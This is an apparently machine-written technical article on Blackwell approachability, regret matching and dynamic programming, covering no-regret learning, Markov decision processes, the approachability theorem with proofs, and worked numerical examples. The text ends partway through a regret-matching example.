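# Blackwell approachability and regret matching in sequential decision problems

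## Repeated decisions, regret and dynamic programming

Blackwell approachability concerns repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single one. Its central theorem, which David Blackwell published in 1956, gives the condition under which a player can steer the long-run average of those lists into a chosen region, however the opponent plays. In 2000, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell built on this theorem to develop regret matching, a rule for repeated choices. The player takes each action with a probability proportional to how much more that action would have earned so far than the player's actual choices did.

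Blackwell approachability and regret matching both belong to the study of sequential decisions, in which someone acts repeatedly and sees consequences along the way. The standard tool is dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the early 1950s. It starts from a full description of how the world responds to each action. Approachability needs no such description, but its guarantee is weaker as a result.

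### The repeated decision

A player has n actions and faces the same choice in every round. In round t the player picks a probability distribution xₜ over the actions. The set of all such distributions is the simplex; with three actions it is a triangle whose corners are the three pure choices. Then a payoff vector uₜ arrives, with one entry per action, listing what each action would have earned in that round. The player earns the inner product

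⟨xₜ, uₜ⟩ = xₜ(1)·uₜ(1) + … + xₜ(n)·uₜ(n),

which is the expected payoff of drawing an action from xₜ. The order of events matters. In the version that Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, sets out, the opponent may look at the player's distribution before choosing the payoffs, while the player never sees the payoffs in advance. "Opponent" is only a name for whatever sets the payoffs. The running example of Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, is the drive to work, where the driver picks a route each morning and learns afterwards how long every route took that day. Nothing ties one day's traffic to the next. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1.

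Regret compares the player's earnings with those of the best single action in hindsight. After T rounds it is

Regret(T) = maxₐ [u₁(a) + … + u_T(a)] − [⟨x₁, u₁⟩ + … + ⟨x_T, u_T⟩].

Three rounds with three actions show the arithmetic:

| Round | Player's distribution | Payoff vector | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.3 |
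| 3 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The player earned 1.3 in total. Always taking the first action would have earned 2, the second 1, and the third 1.5. Regret is measured against the best fixed action, so it is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7, or about 0.23 per round, even though the player earned 0.3 more than the second action would have.

A method of play is no-regret if, for every sequence of payoffs, its average regret, Regret(T)/T, stays below a bound that depends only on T and n and goes to zero as T grows. Average regret can be negative, since a player who happens to switch actions at the right times can beat every fixed action.

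No-regret play has to satisfy n conditions at once, one for each action. The average advantages of the actions over the player form a point with n coordinates, which in the example is (0.7, −0.3, 0.2)/3. A halfspace is the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary, including the boundary itself, and can be written {z : ⟨a, z⟩ ≤ b} for some fixed vector a and number b. Requiring that action i have no advantage confines the point to the halfspace where coordinate i is at most zero, and the n requirements together confine it to the region where no coordinate is positive. Blackwell's theorem suits the problem because it reduces the question of reaching such a region to questions about halfspaces.

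### Why one fixed action, and why chance

The best single action is a weaker standard than the best sequence of actions, which would have earned 3 in the example instead of 2. But no method can keep up with the best sequence, as Blum and Mansour prove. In each round, their opponent assigns a payoff of 1 to the action the player is least likely to choose and 0 to all the others. With n actions, the probability of choosing that action is at most 1/n, so the player earns at most 1/n per round in expectation, while the best sequence earns 1. The expected gap therefore grows by at least 1 − 1/n per round.

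The modest benchmark also has a practical justification. Blum and Mansour imagine selling a decision algorithm to a client who later complains that some simple policy would have done much better. The simplest such policy is a fixed action, such as "always take the northern route", and low regret rules out this complaint for fixed actions. Low regret does not guarantee good results, though, because when the good action keeps changing, every fixed action may do badly, and a no-regret player can do just as badly.

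A player who never randomises cannot guarantee even this benchmark. Whatever rule the player uses, an opponent who knows it can assign payoff 0 to the chosen action in each round and 1 to every other action. The player then earns nothing in T rounds. Since there are n actions, the player took some action at most T/n times, and always taking that action would have earned at least T − T/n. Average regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/n, which is at least one half when n ≥ 2.

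*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the same result and applies it to the rule most people would try first, "follow the leader", which takes whichever action has earned the most so far. Suppose there are two actions, ties go to the first, and the payoff vectors alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rule starts with the first action and earns 0, then switches to the second just as the first pays, and continues to earn 0 in every round, while either action held fixed earns about T/2. A player who gives each action probability ½ earns ½ per round on average and has almost no regret. Follow the leader is optimal if the payoffs are independent draws from one unknown distribution, so the need to randomize comes from the adversary. Randomizing helps only because the opponent cannot foresee the draw; against an opponent who could, the player would in effect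 be deterministic.

No-regret play is possible with randomisation, an idea Hartline traces to work by James Hannan in 1957. The well-known exponential weights method gives each action a probability proportional to (1+ε) raised to the power of that action's total payoff so far. With ε = √(ln n / T), Hartline's bound on its expected average regret is 2√(ln n / T). For three actions, this is about 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.021 after 10,000, so reducing the bound by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many rounds. Regret matching has the same dependence on T, with total regret of order √(nT). This is worse for large n, but regret matching has no learning rate like ε to tune, as Lazarsfeld (2025) points out in *Regret Matching and Blackwell Approachbility*.

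### Markov decision processes

In the repeated decision, an action affects only the payoff of its own round, so Hartline calls the model stateless. In many other decisions, an action also has later effects. For example, a treatment given today changes the patient's condition at next month's visit.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for such cases. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, rewards r(s, a), which again lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A reward that comes t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), measures how far ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

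A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, with which Grand-Clément (2026) starts in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, maps the whole history of states and actions to a distribution over the next action. A stationary policy uses only the current state, and a stationary deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. A stationary deterministic policy is easy to store and explain, whereas a hospital that chose treatments at random, in Grand-Clément's example, would have to justify doing so.

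The value V^π(s) of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a player who starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for a player who first takes action a in state s, whatever π prescribes, and then follows π. The player can use Q-values to compare individual actions in a state.

One of Grand-Clément's small examples has a starting state s₀, a good state G and a bad state B. From s₀, action a₁ leads to G with probability p and to B otherwise; action a₂ has the two probabilities swapped. Either action gives a reward of 1 in G and 0 in B, then returns to s₀. Both actions in s₀ give no immediate reward, so immediate rewards alone can't distinguish them. With p = 0.8 and discount factor γ = 0.9, always picking a₁ gives s₀ a value of 0.9 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 3.79, G a value of 4.41 and B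 a value of 3.41. Taking a₂ once in s₀ and a₁ from then on has a value of 3.25.

### Bellman's equation and two ways to solve it

Write Q⋆(s, a) for the highest Q-value that any policy can reach. Bellman's optimality equation ties these numbers to one another:

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′).

In words, the best total from here is the reward now plus the discounted best total from wherever the action leads. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that Q⋆ is the only solution, and that a player who takes an action with the largest Q⋆ in every state does as well as any policy can, including policies that randomise or remember the whole past. The reason is the Markov property, by which the route to s′ does not affect what the player can earn from there. A deterministic rule fails completely against an adversary, but it is enough here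 because the transition probabilities of an MDP do not change in response to the player's rule.

Value iteration solves the equation by repetition. Start from any table Q₀, put it into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, take the result as Q₁, and go on. Each pass over all states and actions is a sweep. To see why this works, compare Qₖ with Q⋆. The rewards cancel, and what remains is

|Qₖ(s, a) − Q⋆(s, a)| = γ · |Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [maxₐ′ Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′)]|.

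The sum is a weighted average over next states, so its size is at most that of the largest bracket. The largest entries of two lists never differ by more than the lists differ at their worst position, so each bracket is at most the largest entry of |Qₖ₋₁ − Q⋆|. Hence

max |Qₖ − Q⋆| ≤ γ · max |Qₖ₋₁ − Q⋆|,

and after k sweeps the error is at most γᵏ times what it was at the start.

In the three-state example, starting from a table of zeros, the largest error falls from 4.41 to 3.79, 3.41 and then 3.07. The choice of action settles much sooner. After two sweeps the table has 0.72 for a₁ and 0.18 for a₂ in s₀, so the player would already act optimally even though the table's values are still far off. In an engine-replacement problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the policy is likewise correct from the second sweep. Agarwal and colleagues show that acting on a table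 with largest error e loses at most 2e/(1−γ) in value from any state.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that reaching an error of ε takes at most 1/(1−γ) × ln(initial error/ε) sweeps. Apart from the logarithm, this bound depends only on the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). More states make each sweep longer but don't increase the bound. For the example with ε = 0.01, the formula gives 61 sweeps, or about 830 if γ = 0.99.

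Policy iteration keeps a policy instead of a table. In each round, it computes the current policy's Q-values exactly by solving a system of linear equations, then switches every state to the action with the largest Q-value. Agarwal and colleagues show that no Q-value ever falls from one round to the next and that the error is again multiplied by at most γ each round. In the example, the bad policy takes a₂ in s₀ and has a value of 0.95 there. The Q-value of a₁ is 1.49, so policy iteration switches to a₁ and reaches the optimum with that single switch.

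For a fixed γ, the work policy iteration takes is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, but this guarantee no longer holds if γ can be arbitrarily close to 1. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed MDPs with deterministic transitions and at most two actions per state on which policy iteration needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of states. The successive policies in their construction count upward in binary, one increment per round. This is compatible with the γᵏ bound because their discount factor is so close to 1 that the effective horizon is also exponential. A variant using Dantzig's rule changes the action only in the state where the gain is largest, then recomputes. On deterministic MDPs, it stays polynomial whatever the discount factor.

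### Backward from a model, forward from a record

Dynamic programming works from the future to the present. In a problem with a last step H, the player first finds the best action and its value at step H, then uses that value to find the best action at step H − 1, and so on to the beginning. Value iteration does the same thing without a last step. The computation requires the player to know every transition probability and reward before the first move, and these must not change. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Peng and Zhu, 2020) contrasts this with online methods, such as no-regret play, which run forward from history alone, with no information about what comes next.

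Dynamic programming finds the best policy if the model is right, and its error falls geometrically. No-regret play requires only that payoffs stay in a known range, but it guarantees only the performance of the best fixed action, with an average regret that falls like 1/√T. With three actions, the exponential-weights bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01 after about 44,000 rounds. The comparison with the 61 sweeps is imperfect, since a sweep is a calculation that the player does before acting and a round is a decision with real payoffs, but it gives some idea of how much a correct model helps.

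An incorrect model can be worse than no model. Suppose that in the three-state example the player believes p = 0.8 and the truth is 0.2. The planned policy, a₁ forever, then earns 0.95 from s₀ where 3.79 was available, and the plan has no way to correct the error. Robust MDPs, the subject of Grand-Clément's notes, are one response. The player plans for the worst case among a set of possible transition probabilities, though someone still has to specify the set. Suppose instead that the player keeps a record and learns, after every visit to s₀, where each of the two actions would have led. Each visit is then one round of a repeated decision, with payoff 1 for an action that leads to G and 0 for one that leads to B. A no-regret player shifts toward a₂ without estimating p, and the no-regret guarantee holds even if p changes from visit to visit.

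This works neatly because every choice in s₀ leads back to s₀ two steps later, so no choice has a lasting effect. In most MDPs, an action's payoff includes what the player earns in later states, which depends on how the player acts there. Past payoffs therefore partly reflect the player's own past mistakes.

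## Blackwell's approachability theorem

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, gives what each player can guarantee when two players have opposed interests and each result is a single number. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, asked what a player can guarantee when every round yields several numbers. Lists of numbers have no natural order from worse to better, so Blackwell replaced the goal of getting at least a certain amount with the goal of getting a result inside a given region.

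### The game and its target

In each round the player picks an action x from a set X, and the opponent, who may see x first, picks y from a set Y. Both sets are closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, as the simplex does. The payoff u(x, y) is a vector with d coordinates, and the player knows the function u. This function is bilinear, so if the player mixes two actions equally, the payoff against any fixed y is the average of the two separate payoffs. The same holds for the opponent's mixtures.

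The player wants the average payoff to approach a closed, convex target set S. S is approachable if the player has a strategy that drives the distance between the average payoff and S to zero against every opponent, at a rate that does not depend on the opponent. S is excludable if the opponent has a strategy that eventually keeps the average payoff at least a fixed positive distance from S, whatever the player does. One example of a target set is the no-regret region, where no fixed action would have earned more than the player did.

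### One number: the minimax theorem

Suppose first that the payoff is a single number, a cost that the player wants to keep at or below c. The player hides a coin in one hand and pays 1 if the opponent names that hand. If x is the probability of hiding it in the left hand and y the probability that the opponent says "left", the expected cost is xy + (1−x)(1−y). A player who knows y can hide the coin in the hand the opponent is less likely to name, which keeps the expected cost at or below ½. A player who must reveal x first can still choose x = ½, which makes the expected cost exactly ½ for every y.

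Moving first therefore costs nothing, and by the minimax theorem this holds for every bilinear u with a single number as payoff:

minₓ max_y u(x, y) = max_y minₓ u(x, y).

The common number is the value of the game. If c is at least the value, one fixed action keeps the cost of every round, and so the average, at or below c. If c is smaller, the opponent can play in every round a y against which every x costs at least the value, so the average stays above c. Kroer (2020) states in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* that the player can approach the target "at most c" exactly when a single action guarantees it in one round.

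### Two numbers: success only on average

This fails with two coordinates, as *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) shows with a small game. The player picks x and the opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is u(x, y) = (x, y). The target S is the diagonal of the unit square, so the player wants to match the opponent's number. A player who knew y would set x = y. A player who moves first cannot guarantee a match, because the opponent can always pick a number other than x.

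Over many rounds the player need not match each number, only the average, and can make up for earlier misses. One simple rule is to play 1 when the player's own average is behind the opponent's, 0 when it is ahead, and anything when they are level. Suppose the player starts with 0 and the opponent always plays 1:

| Round | Player's x | Payoff | Average payoff | Nearest point of S | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
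| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.354 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.667, 1) | (0.833, 0.833) | 0.236 |
| 4 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.75, 1) | (0.875, 0.875) | 0.177 |

After T rounds the average payoff is (1 − 1/T, 1), at distance 1/(√2·T) from the diagonal. If the opponent switches to 0 in round 5, that round's payoff is (1, 0) and the average moves to (0.8, 0.8), which is on the diagonal. A player who always chose x = ½ would have had an average of (0.5, 1) throughout the first four rounds, at distance 0.354 from the diagonal.

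No opponent can push the average's distance from the target set above 1/(√2·T) after T rounds. When the player's sum is behind the opponent's, the player gains 1 − y on the opponent in the next round. This gain is between 0 and 1, so the shortfall shrinks or becomes a lead of at most 1. The same happens in reverse when the player is ahead. Even if the opponent sees each x before choosing y, the two sums never differ by more than 1, which gives the bound on the distance.

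Approachability also depends on what the player observes. Katz's *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, which came out of a doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, considers a player who learns nothing about the opponent's choices. Such a player can approach a closed set only if there is a fixed mixed action whose possible payoffs all lie in the set. In the matching game, each mixed action's payoffs fill a vertical segment from (x, 0) to (x, 1). The diagonal contains no such segment, so this player cannot approach it.

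### Two forms of the theorem

Blackwell's theorem reduces the repeated game to a condition on a single round, and the condition has two forms. For a closed convex S, these three statements are equivalent:

- S is approachable.
- Halfspace condition: for every halfspace that contains S, the player has a forcing action, that is, an x that keeps u(x, y) in the halfspace for every y.
- Response condition: for every y, the player has an x that puts u(x, y) in S.

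In the matching game, the response is x = y. The diagonal bounds two halfspaces, {z : z₁ ≥ z₂}, which x = 1 forces, and {z : z₁ ≤ z₂}, which x = 0 forces. No single x forces both, so the player cannot stay on the diagonal in every round.

The response condition is usually the easier one to check, while the halfspace condition gives the player something to do in each round. Abernethy and colleagues prove that they are equivalent by applying the minimax theorem to one halfspace at a time. Let the response condition hold, and take any halfspace H = {z : ⟨a, z⟩ ≤ b} that contains S. Now play a game with a single number as payoff, ⟨a, u(x, y)⟩, which the player wants to keep small. Against any y, the response puts u(x, y) in S, hence in H, so this number is at most b. A player who moves second can therefore hold it to b:

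max_y minₓ ⟨a, u(x, y)⟩ ≤ b.

By the minimax theorem, the player can do the same when moving first, so some x keeps the number at or below b for every y. That x is a forcing action for H.

For the other direction, suppose the response condition fails. Then the opponent has an action y₀ such that u(x, y₀) is outside S for every x. The payoffs u(x, y₀) form a closed, bounded and convex set disjoint from S, so a hyperplane strictly separates this set from S. The player cannot force the halfspace on S's side of the hyperplane, because u(x, y₀) lies outside it for every x.

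The same y₀ shows why the conditions are necessary for approachability. If the opponent plays y₀ in every round, the average payoff stays inside that separate set, a fixed distance from S, so S is excludable. A closed convex set is therefore always either approachable or excludable, which is the counterpart of the minimax theorem that Blackwell's title refers to.

The argument does not yield a forcing action for S itself. Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, explains the obstacle as a third player. A point is in S only if it is in every halfspace that contains S. The third player sees the payoff and then picks the direction in which it lies furthest outside S, which in effect helps the opponent. When the target is a single halfspace, the direction is fixed in advance, so the third player has nothing to choose and the minimax theorem applies.

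### The strategy

Blackwell's proof of the remaining step, from the halfspace condition to approachability, is constructive. In the version of Farina (2023), in *Blackwell Approachability*, the player does the following in round t + 1:

1. Compute the average mₜ of the t payoffs so far.
2. If mₜ is in S, or if this is the first round, play anything.
3. Otherwise find sₜ, the point of S nearest to mₜ. This is the projection of mₜ on S.
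4. Take the halfspace whose boundary passes through sₜ at right angles to the line from sₜ to mₜ, and which lies on the far side from mₜ: {z : ⟨mₜ − sₜ, z⟩ ≤ ⟨mₜ − sₜ, sₜ⟩}.
5. Play a forcing action for it.

The halfspace in step 4 contains all of S. If S had a point on the wrong side of the boundary, the segment from sₜ to that point would lie in S and contain a point closer to mₜ than sₜ is. The halfspace condition therefore guarantees that step 5 is possible. One forcing action is the x that minimises the largest value of ⟨mₜ − sₜ, u(x, y)⟩ over y. In a game with finitely many pure actions, the player can find it with a linear program (Perchet, 2013, *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*).

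In the matching game, after the first payoff of (0, 1), the nearest point of S is (0.5, 0.5), the halfspace is {z : z₁ ≥ z₂}, and the forcing action is x = 1. Blackwell's strategy is the rule in the table above.

The player has to remember only the average payoff and the number of rounds, and does not need to observe the opponent's action if the payoff is visible. The player must know u to work out which actions force a halfspace.

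### The distance bound

Write vₜ₊₁ for the payoff of round t + 1 and Dₜ for the distance from mₜ to S. The new average is a weighted mean of the old average and the new payoff, so

mₜ₊₁ − sₜ = [ t·(mₜ − sₜ) + (vₜ₊₁ − sₜ) ] / (t + 1).

Since sₜ is a point of S, Dₜ₊₁ is at most the length of mₜ₊₁ − sₜ. Squaring that length and multiplying by (t + 1)² gives

(t + 1)²·Dₜ₊₁² ≤ t²·Dₜ² + ‖vₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖² + 2t·⟨mₜ − sₜ, vₜ₊₁ − sₜ⟩.

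The strategy enters only in the last term. The forcing action puts vₜ₊₁ in the halfspace, which means exactly that ⟨mₜ − sₜ, vₜ₊₁ − sₜ⟩ ≤ 0. If mₜ was already in S, then sₜ = mₜ and the term is zero. Let B be a number that the distance between a payoff and a point sₜ never exceeds. Then

(t + 1)²·Dₜ₊₁² ≤ t²·Dₜ² + B².

Each round adds at most B² to the quantity t²·Dₜ², which starts at zero. After T rounds it is at most T·B², and dividing by T² and taking the square root gives

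D_T ≤ B/√T.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Let S be the origin and let every payoff have length 1. The sum of the payoffs is then the position of a walker who takes steps of length 1 from the origin. The forcing action ensures that no step has a component pointing away from the origin. The opponent's best reply is a step at right angles to the line back to the origin, and by Pythagoras T such steps take the walker a distance √T away. Dividing by T puts the average payoff at distance 1/√T from the origin.

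B need not be larger than the greatest distance between two possible payoffs, because the player can remove from S any points that no average payoff can reach. If payoffs have length at most L, the bound is 2L/√T, as *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) states it. For the matching game, B = √2 and the bound after 100 rounds is 0.14, while the true distance is at most 0.007. The bound can be very loose for a particular game, but Perchet shows that the 1/√T rate cannot be improved in general. For example, if a fair coin toss sets the payoff to +1 or −1 and the target is 0, the typical distance after T rounds is 1/√T whatever the player does.

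In Blackwell's original setting, players draw pure actions at random, so the average payoff they receive differs from the average expected payoff used in the proof. Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, point out that this gap also shrinks like 1/√T with high probability. As before, the opponent must not see the draw. Otherwise, in the coin game, the opponent would name the correct hand every time, and the player would lose 1 per round instead of ½.

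### Targets that are neither approachable nor excludable

The distance proof works for any closed set, convex or not, as long as the player can force the halfspace at a nearest point. Every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable, but Blackwell gave an example of a nonconvex set that is neither. Perchet retells the example, which has the following rules.

In each round the player enters or stays out. Staying out gives a payoff of (0, 0). If the player enters, the opponent decides whether the payoff is (1, 0) or (1, 1). The first coordinate of the average payoff is therefore the share of rounds in which the player entered, and the second is the share in which the payoff was (1, 1). The target set consists of two vertical segments, one where the first coordinate is ½ and the second is at most ¼, and one where the first coordinate is 1 and the second is at least ¼.

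If the player knows that the game will last 2N rounds, the player can reach the target. The player enters for the first N rounds. If the opponent chose 1 in at least half of them, the player keeps entering, and the final average has first coordinate 1 and second coordinate at least ¼. Otherwise, the player stays out for the remaining N rounds, and the final average has first coordinate ½ and second coordinate at most ¼. By repeating this plan over blocks that are each far longer than all the earlier blocks combined, the player brings the average back near the target infinitely often, so the opponent cannot exclude the target.

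The target is not approachable either, because the player cannot keep the average near it. Late in the game, a single round barely moves the average, so the average cannot jump the gap between the segments. If it is near the left segment, the opponent chooses 1 from then on. Every new payoff is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the average drifts toward points with equal coordinates, none of which is near the left segment. If it is near the right segment, the opponent chooses 0 from then on, and the second coordinate falls toward zero.

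Blackwell asked whether a weaker notion would restore the alternative. A set is weakly approachable if, in every sufficiently long game whose length the player knows in advance, the player has a strategy that brings the final average close to the set. The strategy may depend on the length, as in the example. A set is weakly excludable if the opponent can weakly approach the region outside some neighbourhood of it. In 1992 Vieille proved in *Weak Approachability* that every set is one or the other. The proof replaces the n rounds with a continuous-time game, from time 0 to time 1, in which both players steer a point and the player wants it to end as close to the target as possible. This game has a value. If the value is zero, the player can bring the average close to the target in a long enough discrete game, and if it is positive, the opponent can keep the average away.

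Telgarsky restores a dichotomy in another way, with a weaker condition on the opponent. A set is avoidable if the opponent can force the average payoff out of some fixed neighbourhood of the set infinitely often, but the opponent need not keep it out. If the minimax theorem holds for every scalar game obtained by projecting the payoff onto a direction, every set is either approachable or avoidable. The two-segment target is avoidable.

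Even for convex targets, the theorem depends on how much the player's signals reveal about what happened in the repeated game. Katz showed that the theorem for convex sets still holds with noisy signals if their probabilities distinguish all pairs of actions. It can fail when the signals are less informative. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) describes such a game, with a convex set that is neither approachable nor excludable.

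In games where an action can end play, a player can lose the chance to make up for a bad start. *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* (2016) proves that if only the approaching player can end play, every convex set is still either weakly approachable or weakly excludable. If only the opponent can, none of the paper's three geometric conditions is both necessary and sufficient for weak approachability. Unlike in Blackwell's setting, a weakly approachable convex set in a quitting game may have no single strategy that approaches it for all game lengths.

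### What the strategy costs

Each round requires a projection onto S and a linear program. If S is the region where no coordinate is positive, the projection simply replaces positive entries with zero. If S has a complicated boundary, the projection may be the hardest part of the computation. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2016), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, call projection the "Achilles' heel" of many approachability methods.

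Checking whether the theorem applies can be harder still. The response condition must hold for every y in the opponent's set, and Perchet reports that Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether it does is NP-hard, even if S is a single point. No known method can decide this in time polynomial in the size of the game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A player who skips the check does not lose everything. Suppose that in the matching game the player may only use numbers up to ½. Against y = 1 the best response gives (0.5, 1), which is 0.354 from the diagonal, so the diagonal is no longer approachable. The set of all points within 0.354 of it is. In general, the smallest enlargement of S that the player can approach has a margin equal to

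max_y minₓ distance(u(x, y), S).

The player can bring the average payoff to this enlarged set by using Blackwell's strategy with S itself as the target, without computing the margin. For any average outside the enlarged set, the direction from that set to the average is the same as the direction from S, so the player forces in the same direction with either target.

If each coordinate of the payoff lies between −1 and 1, the payoff can be as long as √d, so B and the bound B/√T grow with √d. Much of this growth comes from using Euclidean distance, which adds up small errors over all coordinates. If distance is measured by the worst coordinate alone, and S limits each coordinate separately, Perchet obtains a bound that grows with √(ln d). For d = 1,000, √d is about 32 and √(ln d) about 2.6. The method replaces the squared distance with the function (1/η)·ln(e^{ηz₁} + … + e^{ηz_d}), which the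 largest coordinate dominates, and takes its direction from that function's gradient. When S is the region where no coordinate is positive and the player knows T, the bound is 2√(ln d / T), the same expression as for exponential weights.

### Response-based strategies

In some problems the response is easy to find but the projection onto S is hard. Bernstein and Shimkin built a strategy for these problems that never projects onto S. It tracks the average payoff and the average of a sequence of target points that the player constructs in S. Because S is convex, the average of the target points is also in S, so the player only has to make the average payoff approach it.

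Let λ be the average target point minus the average payoff after the rounds so far. In the next round, the player proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the game with the single-number payoff ⟨λ, u(x, y)⟩, which the player wants to make large and the opponent small. This gives a best action x for the player and a best action y\* for an imaginary opponent.
2. Play x.
3. Find a response x\* to y\*, so that u(x\*, y\*) is in S, and add this point to the target points.

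The method still works if the real opponent does not play y\*, again because of the minimax theorem. Let w be the value of the game in step 1. Since x is the player's best action, the real payoff satisfies ⟨λ, u(x, y)⟩ ≥ w for every y. Since y\* is the opponent's best action, ⟨λ, u(x\*, y\*)⟩ ≤ w whatever x\* is. So in the direction λ, in which the payoffs lag behind, the new payoff is at least as far along as the new target point. The cross term in the expansion of the squared length of λ, as in Blackwell's proof, is therefore at most zero. After T rounds the length of λ, and hence the distance from the average payoff to S, is at most ρ/√T, where ρ is the greatest distance between two payoffs.

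In the matching game, let the first payoff be (0, 1) and the first target point (0.5, 0.5). Then λ = (0.5, −0.5), and the game in step 1 has payoff 0.5x − 0.5y. The player's best action is x = 1 and the imaginary opponent's is y\* = 1. The response x\* = 1 gives the target point (1, 1). If the real opponent also plays 1, the average payoff becomes (0.5, 1) and the average target point (0.75, 0.75). These match the second row of the table, although the player has not computed any nearest point.

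The linear program in step 1 does not involve S, and step 3 is often a plain optimisation problem. For no-regret play, step 3 amounts to finding the best action against a known y. The player can also define the target through the responses, by choosing a desirable response to each y and letting S be the smallest closed convex set that contains the resulting payoffs. This S meets the response condition by construction. Bernstein and Shimkin use this approach for regret with side constraints and for costs that depend on the whole history of play, where projections are awkward.

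When S is unbounded, as the no-regret target is, the basic version needlessly pulls the average payoff toward the average target point when the payoff has overshot it in a harmless direction, such as by earning more than necessary. Bernstein and Shimkin correct this by removing from λ the part that points in such directions, and the ρ/√T bound still holds. They also let the player act freely whenever the average payoff is inside S, provided that λ is then reset to zero. Without the reset, the two averages could drift apart while the player acts freely.

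## Regret as a vector payoff and the regret-matching rule

When the target set of an approachability game is the no-regret region, Blackwell's strategy reduces to a rule that a player can carry out by hand.

### The regret game

Write ℓ for the payoff vector of a round, since u now stands for the vector payoff of the game. The player picks a distribution x from the simplex, the opponent picks ℓ, and the result is

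u(x, ℓ) = ℓ − ⟨ℓ, x⟩·1,

where 1 is the vector whose n entries all equal one. Entry i is what action i would have earned in the round minus what the player earned. The sum of these vectors over all rounds is the regret vector R, and their average is m = R/t after t rounds. The target set S consists of all vectors with no positive entry.

The point of S nearest to m has zeros in place of m's positive entries. The distance from m to S is therefore the length of [m]⁺, the vector that keeps the positive entries of m and has zeros elsewhere. The average regret is the largest entry of m. If that entry is positive, then

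largest entry of m ≤ distance(m, S) ≤ √n · largest entry of m.

The first inequality holds because the squared distance is the sum of the squared positive parts of the entries, which includes the square of the largest. The second holds because the sum has at most n nonzero terms and none is larger than that square. So the distance goes to zero exactly when the positive part of the average regret does, and approaching S is equivalent to no-regret play. In the three-round example that introduced regret, m was (0.7, −0.3, 0.2)/3, so the average regret was 0.233 and the distance was 0.243.

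S is approachable because it satisfies the response condition. If the player knew ℓ, they could put all probability on an action with the largest payoff, and no entry of u(x, ℓ) would be positive. The player can use Blackwell's strategy to approach S without knowing ℓ.

### The rule

Suppose that the average mₜ has a positive entry, and let sₜ be the nearest point of S. Then mₜ − sₜ = [mₜ]⁺. In every coordinate either [mₜ]⁺ or sₜ is zero, so their inner product is zero, and the halfspace that the player has to force is

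{z : ⟨[mₜ]⁺, z⟩ ≤ 0}.

Let c be the sum of the entries of [mₜ]⁺ and let p = [mₜ]⁺/c. The entries of p are nonnegative and add up to one, so p is itself a distribution over the actions. For any x and ℓ,

⟨[mₜ]⁺, u(x, ℓ)⟩ = c·⟨p, ℓ⟩ − c·⟨ℓ, x⟩ = c·⟨ℓ, p − x⟩.

If x = p, this expression is zero whatever the opponent does, so p is a forcing action. It is the only one, because for any other x the opponent can make the expression positive by assigning a high payoff to the actions where p(i) exceeds x(i) and a low payoff to the rest.

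Since R and m differ only by the factor t, the player can work with totals:

xₜ₊₁(i) = [Rₜ(i)]⁺ / ([Rₜ(1)]⁺ + … + [Rₜ(n)]⁺).

This is regret matching (RM). When no action has positive regret, Blackwell's theorem permits any distribution, and the player usually plays all actions with equal probability. In general, Blackwell's strategy needs a projection and a linear program in every round, but here the player only adds up regrets and divides each positive regret by the sum of the positive regrets.

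In the following example, the player starts with equal probabilities:

| Round | Distribution | Payoff vector | Player earns | Regrets of the round | R after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, −1, −1) | (2, −1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | (0, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 2, 4) | 1 | (−1, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 3) |

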